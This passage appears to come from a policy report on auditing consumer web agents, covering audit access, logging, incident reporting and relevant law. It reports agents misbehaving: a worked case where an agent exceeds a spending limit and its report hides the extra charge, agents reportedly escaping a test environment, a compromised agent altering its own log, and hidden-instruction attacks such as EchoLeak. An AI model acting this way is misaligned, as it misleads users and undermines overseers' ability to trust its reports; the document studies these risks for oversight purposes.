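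For most web agents, the best auditor is probably a security firm or an academic group whose contract gives it inside access. The lead auditor may need subcontractors, because one team may not have the skills both to attack an agent with hidden instructions and to measure how often users catch its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and speed to do this work. They see a role for an official "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation.

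### The access an audit needs

The auditor needs access to the same version of the agent that customers get, including its scaffold, and should be told of any update during the tests. Since a developer could supply a more careful version for the audit, the auditor should also repeat some tests from ordinary customer accounts that the developer doesn't know about. The developer should provide a separate switch for each guardrail and a record of which guardrail stopped which action.

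The contract should also guarantee the auditor enough runs. Showing that an error rate is low can take thousands of runs, which may exceed the usage cap on a consumer subscription. The auditor needs full logs of those runs, because a screen recording doesn't show hidden text in the page's code or what the agent's software sent to the model.

Testing can look like abuse, so an auditor who asks an agent to post false reviews may lose the account or receive a legal threat. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", which are promises not to punish good-faith testing if auditors follow established good practice. A developer can make that promise only for itself, so websites may still block the agent or sue. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites several lawsuits by online platforms against AI companies, including Amazon's against Perplexity. Auditors should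 get the owner's written permission before testing on a live website, or use a closed copy instead.

Access gets harder when several companies supply parts of one agent. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they examined ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that many of those agents came from companies other than the model's developer. These companies may be unable to freeze the model's version or hand over its reasoning. The auditor should find out who controls each part before signing, and the final report should list any tests the auditor could not run because a supplier refused.

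### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by December 31, 2025. For each agent, they looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, including 24 of the 40 for browser agents.

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
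| No public information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Detailed record of actions available, with the model's visible reasoning | 10 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| System card for the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Perplexity's Comet acted with as little supervision as any agent in the index, but the team found no safety evaluation or third-party testing of it.

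A developer with a blank entry may still have run the test, because the team counted only public information. The team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The survey predates Meta's Muse and OpenAI's 2026 system cards, so some of the counts have probably changed. Auditors can best use the blanks as a list of documents to request.

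Published documents can also lack detail. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for giving vague assurances, without supporting evidence, about reducing risks. If a system card describes a safeguard but gives no test result for it, the evidence for that safeguard should be counted as missing.

### Agents as audit tools

Automated agents can do some of the auditor's work. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* describes an agent, built with GPT-5 and the Browser Use scaffold, that looked for dark patterns on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law lets people ask these companies what they hold. The agent worked through each site's process for making such a request, stopped before the final submission, and reported which of eight dark patterns it had found.

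People first examined 100 of the sites by hand to measure its accuracy. Even they found the judgments difficult. On the first 20 sites, two reviewers scored 0.52 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.74 on the next 20, after they discussed their differences.

The agent correctly identified whether a pattern was present 70.8% of the time when given only definitions of the patterns. Adding an auditor's role, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised this to 86.7%. With these additions, 88% of the patterns it flagged were real, and it found 74.4% of the patterns that people had found. It caught 90.9% of needless extra steps but only 40.5% of cases of hidden information, which was often behind a disguised link or inside a collapsed section.

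These figures probably overstate the agent's performance. The researchers drew many of the worked examples from the same 100 sites, although they removed details specific to each company. They also measured accuracy only on the 87 sites where the agent finished the process. If the other 13 sites had as many dark patterns on average, the agent found about 65% of the total.

The software also overstated how often the agent finished. Its built-in success signal showed completion rates of 95% for the first 100 sites and 89% for the other 356, while a stricter check gave 87% and 79%. Crashes, timeouts and network faults caused 26.7% of the failures, and security measures such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, caused another 25.8%. The researchers chose not to disguise the agent to get past these measures. An auditor who makes the same choice should report blocked sites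 as untested, not as free of dark patterns.

The agent cost about 52 cents per site, so an auditor could afford to check thousands of pages. The researchers recommend using such agents to find likely problems and leaving borderline cases to people. People should also check a random sample of pages on which the agent found nothing.

This was an audit of websites, with one run per site, so it doesn't show how well an agent can audit another agent. It does suggest having software sort recordings of test runs and survey the dark patterns users are likely to meet, while people look for anything a page hides, such as a late fee.

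### Reconstructing a disputed purchase

When a user disputes a purchase, the log may be the only good evidence of what the agent did. It should contain at least:

- the user's instruction, word for word
- each page in the form the agent received it
- each action and its time
- any approval request as the user saw it, and the user's answer
- the amount in the basket, in the approval request and on the order confirmation
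- the agent's final report to the user

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends keeping the versions of the model and scaffold, and the contents of the shopping cart before, during and after the agent's visit. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an agent security incident needs. It recommends recording whose identity and permissions the agent used for each action. It also points out that the screen coordinates of a click mean little to an investigator, so the log should name the button.

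Suppose the user who wanted running shoes for less than $120 later disputes a card charge of $124. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Instruction: buy black running shoes, size 9, for less than $120 |
| 10:03 | Basket before the agent's visit: empty |
| 10:04 | Product page: shoes $109, with a pre-ticked box for a $15 protection plan |
| 10:04 | Action: clicked "Add to basket" without changing the box |
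| 10:05 | Basket: shoes $109, protection plan $15, total $124 |
| 10:06 | Approval request: "Buy these shoes for $109?" The user clicked "Approve" |
| 10:06 | Action: clicked "Place order" |
| 10:07 | Order confirmation: $124 |
| 10:07 | Agent's report: "I ordered your shoes for $109" |

The trouble began with a dark pattern, a box that the retailer had already ticked. The agent left it ticked and went over the user's limit. The user had approved a payment of $109, which didn't include the plan, and the agent's report then hid the extra charge. The developer should fix the approval request first, because the correct total would have given the user a chance to stop the order.

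Gaps in the log would limit what an investigator could conclude. Without the product page, nobody could tell whether the retailer or the agent had ticked the box. Without the wording of the approval request, the developer could argue that the user had accepted the full $124. And if the log had started at checkout, the investigator couldn't rule out that the plan was left over from an earlier visit.

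The model's written reasoning might show whether the agent overlooked the box or noticed it and carried on. Ezell and colleagues consider this reasoning useful but warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced an action. An investigator should treat it as a clue and give more weight to the record of pages and clicks.

### Keeping the log

Developers may not keep logs long enough to help resolve disputes. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its rules. If an agent signs a user up for a free month, the first charge may arrive after a 30-day log is deleted. Some business customers' contracts have the developer store nothing by default, and this may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as purchases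 through a user's account.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might alter its own log, and they call for tamper-proof storage. One common technique gives each entry a code computed from the entry before it, so that an entry changed later no longer matches the code in the next one. The developer should also store a copy of the log where the agent can't reach it.

A good log helps only if the developer hands it over. According to Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), makers of self-driving vehicles must share operational data so that insurers, regulators and courts can establish who was at fault. The brief suggests a similar approach for AI agents, with mandatory logs of their decisions. Until a law requires this, the audit contract should state how quickly the developer must produce a log and in what form.

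### Agent identifiers

An auditor can check the developer's log against a shop's records, but only if the shop knows which orders came from an agent. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which show others that an AI agent is involved and possibly which one. An identifier could link to an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the people or companies responsible for it. The designer has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent.

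Joshi noted in April 2025 that websites had no standard way to tell AI traffic from human traffic. By the end of the year, developers had built parts of a solution. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents had published, stable identification details and internet addresses that websites could check. Six others presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

ChatGPT agent was the only one to sign its requests cryptographically. The website checks each signature against a key that OpenAI has published. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT agent, but an investigator still needs the log to check whether the user approved the purchase.

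### Incident reports

Logs and identifiers help explain a known incident, but someone has to report it first. Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed systems through which both people and agents could report incidents. An agent that deals with other agents might encounter problems that no developer can see, especially when someone runs an agent on their own computer. Agents could also flood such a system with false reports, so it would need to filter them out.

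Channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents are fragmented. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them. Three allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organizations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name or left other details to free text, although developers said they also needed the version and whether the person had used the model through a website, an app or another company's product.

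Longpre and colleagues built an open-source form that asks for these details in a standard format and can send one report to several developers and incident databases. Their study doesn't show whether the form leads to faster fixes, and they tested it with researchers and security experts, not with shoppers who had received the wrong order. An auditor should therefore also test the developer's ordinary complaint channel by reporting a few staged errors and timing the responses.

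Public incident reports rarely contain enough information to identify the cause. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices don't explain why the model followed the instructions. To judge the fix, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed.

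### The privacy cost

A complete log of a web agent's activity is also a detailed record of its user, which might include medical searches, a home address, private emails and every product the user considered. Chan and colleagues (2024) warned that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance, and suggested limiting both the detail in the records and the number that any one party can see. For example, a regulator studying error rates might get only totals, while an investigator with a good reason could see one user's full log.

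Identifiers carry similar risks. An attacker who learns which agent belongs to a wealthy user could target that agent with hidden instructions. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

Incident reports can leak information too. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential details in the report that follows. They therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses. In the shoe dispute, a public report would need the pre-ticked box, the wrong approval total and the software versions, but not the user's name, address or shoe size.

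For a shopping agent, a reasonable compromise is to keep full logs of tasks that end in a payment, a message or a deletion, and to delete most other logs sooner. Users should be able to download their own logs, since they are most likely to need them in a dispute.

### When to audit again

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors should repeat the full audit when an agent gets a new model, because newer models don't always make fewer serious errors. They should also repeat it when the agent gains a major new power, such as access to saved cards or a memory that lasts between tasks.

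When a guardrail changes, the auditor may need to repeat only part of the audit. If the developer raises the amount an agent can spend without approval, the auditor should rerun the purchase, scam and dark-pattern tests, but can probably skip the tests for publishing falsehoods. It is harder to limit retesting after a change to the scaffold, since that can alter what the agent sees on every page. Developers may also make changes without announcing them. To detect these, the auditor can run a small, fixed set of tests every month from ordinary customer accounts.

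A cluster of incidents should prompt a new audit even if the product hasn't changed, because websites and scams change too. The auditor can set the threshold in advance. Suppose the last audit supported a rate of at most one serious error in 10,000 tasks, the agent does a million tasks a month, and users report one in ten serious errors. The developer should expect no more than about ten reports a month. If errors are independent, 20 or more reports would arrive by chance in about 0.3% of months, so 20 reports would be a good reason to investigate.

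The main weakness of this calculation is that developers seldom know what share of errors users report. Reports may also rise because the agent has more users or the reporting form has become easier to find. The threshold should therefore scale with the number of tasks, and it shouldn't be the only trigger for a review. One emptied bank account justifies an immediate review, as do three complaints about the same unwanted subscription from the same shop.

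## What laws require and what bills propose

When an agent buys the wrong shoes or pays a fake shop, the user bears the loss unless the seller, the bank or the agent's developer has to reimburse them. Most of the law that decides this is older than web agents, and how it applies to them is largely unsettled. Lawmakers have begun to propose rules specifically for agents. None of the measures below would require the developer of an ordinary shopping agent to hire an outside auditor.

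### When an agent buys the wrong thing

An order placed by an agent is usually a binding contract. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. If an agent mistakenly orders shoes in a European size 9, the shop can treat the order as if the user had placed it.

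The Act's rule for mistakes fits web agents poorly. Someone who makes an error while dealing with a shop's software can cancel the transaction if the software gave them no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly and return the goods. The rule covers errors made by an individual, and it is doubtful whether an error by the individual's own software counts. Most checkout pages also give buyers a chance to correct mistakes, in which case the right to cancel doesn't apply.

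Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract formed by software stands only if the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. A user could argue that an order triggered by a hidden instruction fails this test. The argument is weaker when the agent only misjudged what the user wanted, because the user did ask it to make a purchase. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

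In 2017, a trading program run by the company B2C2 sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 250 times its market price after a fault at the exchange Quoine. Quoine reversed the trades. In 2020, Singapore's highest court held that Quoine had no right to do so, basing its decision on what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when writing the program. That program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input. Nobody writes a language model's purchase decisions in advance, so the court's approach is hard to apply to a web agent.

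Cancellation rights often matter more than contract theory. In the EU and the UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which would cover the shoes. Exceptions include perishable food and hotel rooms for fixed dates, so the right wouldn't cover the unwanted eggs or the room in New York. The United States has no general federal right to cancel an online purchase, so buyers there depend mostly on the shop's return policy.

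### When an agent pays a fraudster

Payment law protects customers well against payments they didn't authorize, and much less well against payments they made because someone deceived them. The table shows the most a customer normally loses:

| Payment | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized card payment | $50 on a credit card; $50 on a debit card if reported within two business days, more after that | €50 | £35 |
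| Bank transfer the customer made after being deceived | The whole amount, in most cases | The whole amount, in most cases | Up to £100, for losses of up to £85,000 |

The European and British limits don't protect customers who were grossly negligent. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new rules that will extend refunds to customers deceived by someone posing as their bank.

It isn't obvious which row an agent's payment belongs in. The US rules for debit cards and transfers define an unauthorized payment as one that someone other than the customer starts, without authority and without benefit to the customer. They exclude payments by anyone the customer gave the card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person's payments are no longer authorized. If the agent is merely the user's tool, then the user started the payment, and if its developer counts as a separate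 person, then the user gave that person the card. Either way, a user who saved a card in the agent may struggle to show that its purchases were unauthorized. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers existing payment rules only partial analogies.

This can make the outcome of an attack depend on a technical detail. If a hidden instruction gets the agent to reveal a card number and the attacker uses it, a stranger has made the payment, and the ordinary protection should apply. If the instruction gets the agent to pay the attacker directly, the bank can argue that the customer's own software made the payment.

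In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The outcome of a dispute like the one over the running shoes could therefore depend on a log of the approval request.

British banks have had to reimburse most victims of transfer scams since October 2024, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The scheme covers consumers whom a fraudster has deceived. If a hidden instruction deceives an agent but not its user, a bank might argue that the user doesn't qualify. The scheme doesn't cover card payments, but British credit card lenders share liability with the seller for purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000. A user whose agent paid a fake shop by credit card could claim from the lender if nothing arrived.

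The global banks that warned about shopping agents in September 2026 would have to refund many losses if courts and regulators treated agents' mistakes as unauthorized payments, so they have reason to want other companies to share the cost. Their warning could still be right, but it imposes no legal duty on anyone.

### Claims against the developer

A user who can't recover the money from the shop or the bank might seek it from the agent's developer. In the United States, terms of service usually limit what a developer owes, and many state courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. In the EU, a digital service has to match its description and perform as consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the user can demand a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract. British law requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't exclude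 that duty in a consumer contract. A user could prove a breach of these standards more easily if the agent regularly buys unwanted extras than if it made one bad purchase. Either side could use an audit report with a measured error rate as evidence.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects they introduce through updates.

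The directive won't cover most shopping errors, because it applies to injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal data, but not to purely financial loss, such as $2,000 an agent spent on the wrong flight. A user whose agent deleted years of family photographs might have a claim. Someone who missed a dose because of a wrongly dated medication reminder, one of Operator's errors in 2025, could claim if missing the dose harmed their health and they could show that the agent was defective.

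The directive also gives developers a reason to keep logs. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Dark patterns when the visitor is an agent

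The rules on dark patterns still apply to a retailer when its visitor is an agent, and those that govern the page itself carry over most clearly. In the EU and the UK, a shop can't charge for an extra that the buyer accepted only by leaving a box ticked, and a buyer who is charged can get the money back. The ban doesn't depend on who failed to untick the box, so the user who ended up with the $15 protection plan should be entitled to a refund. In the EU, an order button must also make clear that clicking it creates an obligation to pay, or the consumer isn't bound. If an agent mistook a vaguely labeled order button for a "next" button, its user would have a good argument that the order isn't binding.

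Broader bans are harder to apply. Under EU and British law, a practice is generally unfair if it is likely to change the decisions of an average consumer. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using interface design to deceive or manipulate the people who use them. A countdown that would mislead a person is still unlawful when an agent reads it. But the average consumer would never read a line of text that only software can see, so it wouldn't mislead them. Laws on fraud or computer misuse might cover such text if it triggers a payment, but it is unclear whether they cover text that merely praises a product to agents. Davis Wright Tremaine expects persuasion to be difficult to distinguish from interference.

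In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A retailer could argue that customers could avoid the harm by doing their own shopping, and the FTC could reply that using an agent is reasonable. A separate law requires sellers of online subscriptions to get the customer's "express informed consent" before charging. If an agent signed up for a subscription without telling the customer, the customer wasn't informed, but the seller may not have known that.

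The FTC has enforced these rules against large companies. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling hard. The agency's cases against AI companies have been narrower. The 2024 cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues list, including one against DoNotPay over its "AI lawyer", were about exaggerated marketing. None addressed an agent that steers its own user, though the researchers think the FTC's powers over unfair practices could cover one.

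### How the EU AI Act covers web agents

The EU's AI Act has no category for web agents. It classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use. The listed high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and access to essential services, but not online shopping. A company's agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but the duties for such uses now start on December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028.

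Those duties include human oversight and automatic logs that companies must keep for at least six months. For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, so even a high-risk agent often wouldn't need an outside assessment.

Some parts of the Act already apply to ordinary web agents:

- Providers have to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This could cover an agent that messages a landlord for its user.
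- The Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. An agent that pushed its user into a ruinous investment might qualify, but one that favored a slightly dearer kettle would not.
- Developers of general-purpose models have to document them. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer also has to test it and report serious incidents.

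The rules for AI models come closest to requiring a safety test, but they apply to the model, not to the finished agent with its scaffold and guardrails. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the rate of unauthorized transactions can differ fivefold between the two.

Genasci Smith and colleagues see the same gap in American state laws, which attach duties to decisions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. An agent that picks a more expensive product because the agent's provider earns a commission on it falls outside those categories, and the user cannot see this happen. Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one focused on transparency.

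### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the most detailed American proposal for consumer agents. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that Warner introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, with no other sponsor. His office had released a discussion draft, also titled *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), in June. The introduced bill has the same number of pages and cites the same statutes, which suggests that little changed, but details attributed below to the draft are worth checking against the bill.

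The bill would give users the right to have a registered agent act for them on large online platforms "on the same terms as a user". Platforms would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, a threshold Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* also highlights. The bill would make it much harder for Amazon to keep blocking outside agents.

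Under the draft, platforms could charge reasonable fees for heavy use. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Senator Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Platforms could also refuse an agent for security reasons, but they would have to report the refusal to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal.

In return for access, agents would owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee, which no contract or consent form could waive. The draft's wording is broad, but an audit could produce evidence on each duty:

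| Duty in the June draft | Evidence an audit could supply |
|---|---|
| Don't benefit at the user's expense | Purchases with and without a product that earns the provider money |
| Avoid foreseeable harm and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | Serious errors on ordinary tasks |
| Act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person | Results on dark patterns and scams, compared with people's results |
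| Protect user data and use it only for the task | What the agent enters in optional form fields |
| Keep real-time records and show them to the user on request | Reconstruction of a disputed purchase from the log |
| Don't pass authority to another company's agent without express permission | Tasks in which another agent offers to take over |

The comparison with a prudent person could be lenient. People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both DECEPTICON and SusBench, so a provider could argue that an agent that falls for them at the same rate acts as prudently as its users do. The FTC might answer that the typical shopper isn't prudent. The draft doesn't settle this question, which would determine how low an agent's error rate must be.

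The draft also makes a provider responsible for its agent's violations only when they form a "pattern or practice", although the provider must always take reasonable measures to prevent them. A single $2,000 mistake might have no consequences for the provider, but a small error repeated across thousands of users could get the provider removed from the register. The provider could also face large fines for such an error, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

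### Registration and certification

The draft would require providers to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let them register by self-attestation, a signed statement that they meet the requirements. The FTC or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make agents wait for that evaluation, so an untested agent could apparently operate for six months.

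Outside certification would be voluntary under the draft. A certificate from a body recognized by the FTC would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider complies with its duties, so anyone who accused it of a violation would have to prove otherwise. Recognized certifiers would have to publish standards and periodically assess whether providers meet them. The draft doesn't require certifiers to run the agent, so a review of documents might be enough. A certificate based only on documents would be a poor substitute for test results, but it would have the same legal effect as a certificate based on testing.

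The draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. A certifier that earned a quarter of its revenue from each of four providers would still be allowed, even though each provider could threaten to switch to a more lenient certifier.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would have to identify or write technical standards within 180 days. The standards would cover how a platform verifies an agent's identity and authority, how a user revokes that authority and how agents create auditable records. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that providers would not have to use these standards, and suggest making their use a condition of registration. Experience with MCP, a widely used protocol that connects agents to tools, supports their concern. Authorization is optional in MCP, so developers have implemented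 it unevenly.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill's largest omission is a rule on who pays when an agent acts without authority. Davis Wright Tremaine finds nothing in the bill that divides losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, and nothing on when an agent can bind its user to a contract. The older laws would still govern the hotel booking, the hidden instruction and the unauthorized order.

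Under the draft, the FTC would set up a working group on losses from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake". The group would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government, but not harm to consumers. Users could file complaints with the FTC, but the draft gives them no express right to sue.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and deal with a site as if they were the user. The bill envisages agents using a separate entrance. Current agents such as Muse, auto browse and ChatGPT agent all work in a browser, and a provider could try to avoid registration by keeping its agent there. The access rules also wouldn't cover small shops, which can pre-tick boxes just as large ones can.

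The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and appears to still be there. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked a Warner bill on AI safety around October 1, but that description better fits Warner's Secure AI Development Act. That act would require government testing of the most advanced models before release, according to *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Warner's package would therefore require tests for national security risks, but not for the risk that an agent spends its user's money badly.

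### Proposals on liability and loyalty

Other senators have started with liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley used a hearing on September 30 to announce a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Hawley, a Republican, disagrees with much of his party and the White House on AI regulation. The hearing followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law about such attacks may do little to help someone with an unwanted subscription.

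A broader draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office has sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to businesses or consumers, and on "unconscionable" limits on that liability. It also includes an evaluation program for advanced AI. Liability rules like these address the main gap in Warner's bill. They could also encourage audits without requiring them, because a developer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to look for them.

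Genasci Smith and colleagues concentrate on conflicts of interest. They want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and supply agents, because software has no assets and can't be sued. The duty would apply only while an agent acts for a user, and would start in regulated sectors such as finance and healthcare. It would include four obligations:

1. Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other deals that could influence the agent.
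2. Don't let the agent steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The brief argues that disclosure alone isn't enough, because users never see the options an agent rejected. It also doubts that lawsuits would enforce the duty, since a user who paid $20 too much for a hotel rarely finds out and has little reason to sue. These are strong reasons to audit agents for such steering, but the brief doesn't ask for audits. It proposes that companies report to the FTC any unauthorized actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions. These reports would miss much of the steering, because users and companies may not record a slightly worse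 hotel as an incident.

The fourth obligation has the same weakness as any confirmation, since users often approve bad actions.

### Guidance from the UK, Singapore and Australia

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents and consumer law in March 2026. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does to customers, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance mainly concerns agents that work for businesses, such as those that handle refunds. It explains duties under existing law, which the authority can enforce with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

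Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit what an agent can access, decide which actions need human approval, test agents before launch and monitor them afterward. It also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much to check it properly. Of the three countries' guidance, Singapore's is the closest to an audit plan.

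Australia has relied mostly on existing law. A government review in 2025 found that Australian consumer law was broadly suited to AI products. Australia's guidance for businesses that adopt AI is voluntary. It covers testing, monitoring and human control for AI in general, but doesn't give tests for agents that shop.

### What each measure requires

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Audit, self-declaration, records or nothing |
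|---|---|---|
| Contract, payment and consumer law | In force | No audit; records matter once there is a dispute |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after December 9 | No audit; courts can order disclosure of records |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Records; the developer also tests the most powerful models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Self-declaration in most cases, and records |
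| AI AGENT Act | Bill in committee | Self-declaration and records; certification is optional |
| Hawley's planned bill | Announced | Liability after harm |
| Blackburn's draft | Draft | Liability after harm, and an evaluation program for advanced AI |
| Stanford brief | Proposal | Disclosures and incident reports |
| Banks' warning | Statement | Nothing |
| UK guidance | Explains existing law | Nothing beyond existing duties |
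| Singapore and Australian guidance | Voluntary | Nothing; both recommend testing |

An auditor can still use several of these measures as criteria. An audit for the British market, for example, could count every pre-ticked extra the agent accepts and list separately those the shop had no right to charge for. The user can reclaim that money, but only if the agent's report mentions the charge.

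## Arguments for and against mandatory audits

Developers can sell an ordinary shopping agent without any outside testing. Support for requiring such testing is growing, though most of it concerns AI models rather than agents. In September 2026, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a congressional bill with support from both parties. Under the bill, the biggest AI developers would need independent audits of their language models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first federal mandate of its kind the company had supported. The same month, California's governor signed laws creating a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

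The arguments below are about audits of the finished agent, because an audit of the model alone can miss the scaffold and guardrails that determine whether a user loses money.

### What users can't find out for themselves

New users have no experience with an agent to judge it by, and even a year of personal use is weak evidence that it is safe. If an agent buys one thing a week for a year without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 5.6%, or about one task in 18. Few people keep count, and some errors, such as a small unwanted charge, are easy to miss.

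Joshi argued in 2025 that users can't learn much from developers' documents either. Joshi also objected that companies include agents in premium subscriptions while calling them "research previews" or "prototypes", which lets the companies profit early and avoid blame. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* similarly complains that agents get more data, trust and access, "and even less responsibility".

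Developers could answer these complaints by publishing more. At the end of 2025, 25 of 30 widely used agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Even if developers published more, they would still choose which tests to run and which results to release, which is why Brundage and colleagues want independent audits. Outside assessors can also reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

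Security firms and academics already test agents without any mandate, but usually without inside access.

### Losses to other people, and flaws that repeat

Someone who accepts a risky agent because it saves time may be making a reasonable choice, but agents can also harm people who never made that choice. Examples include Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked in an article, a restaurant that receives false reviews, and a patient whose medical details an agent emails to a stranger. Safety labels wouldn't protect them because they don't choose the agent. This is a better argument for mandatory audits than users' ignorance is, but it only works if the required audit covers harm to outsiders. An audit that tested only purchases would not check for attacks like the one on Shambaugh.

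Scale is another reason to treat agents differently from human shoppers, because copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake, while people's mistakes vary. Suppose a flaw adds an unwanted $15 charge to one task in 10,000. An agent that does 2.5 million tasks a day would cost its users $3,750 a day, or about $1.4 million a year, but no user would have much reason to investigate such a small charge. If an audit cost $500,000 and led to a fix, the fix would save users that amount in about four and a half months.

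For an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day, the same flaw would cost users about $5,500 a year, far less than the audit. These prices and error rates are assumptions, but the argument from scale is stronger for auditing popular agents than for auditing every agent.

The harm may also spread beyond individual purchases. In Tech Policy Press, the law professor Ellen Goodman quotes two scholars who argue that a tool becomes "a form of market infrastructure" when it decides which products and sellers people see. If a popular agent always picks sponsored products over others, honest sellers lose sales too.

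### Tests that date and certificates that mislead

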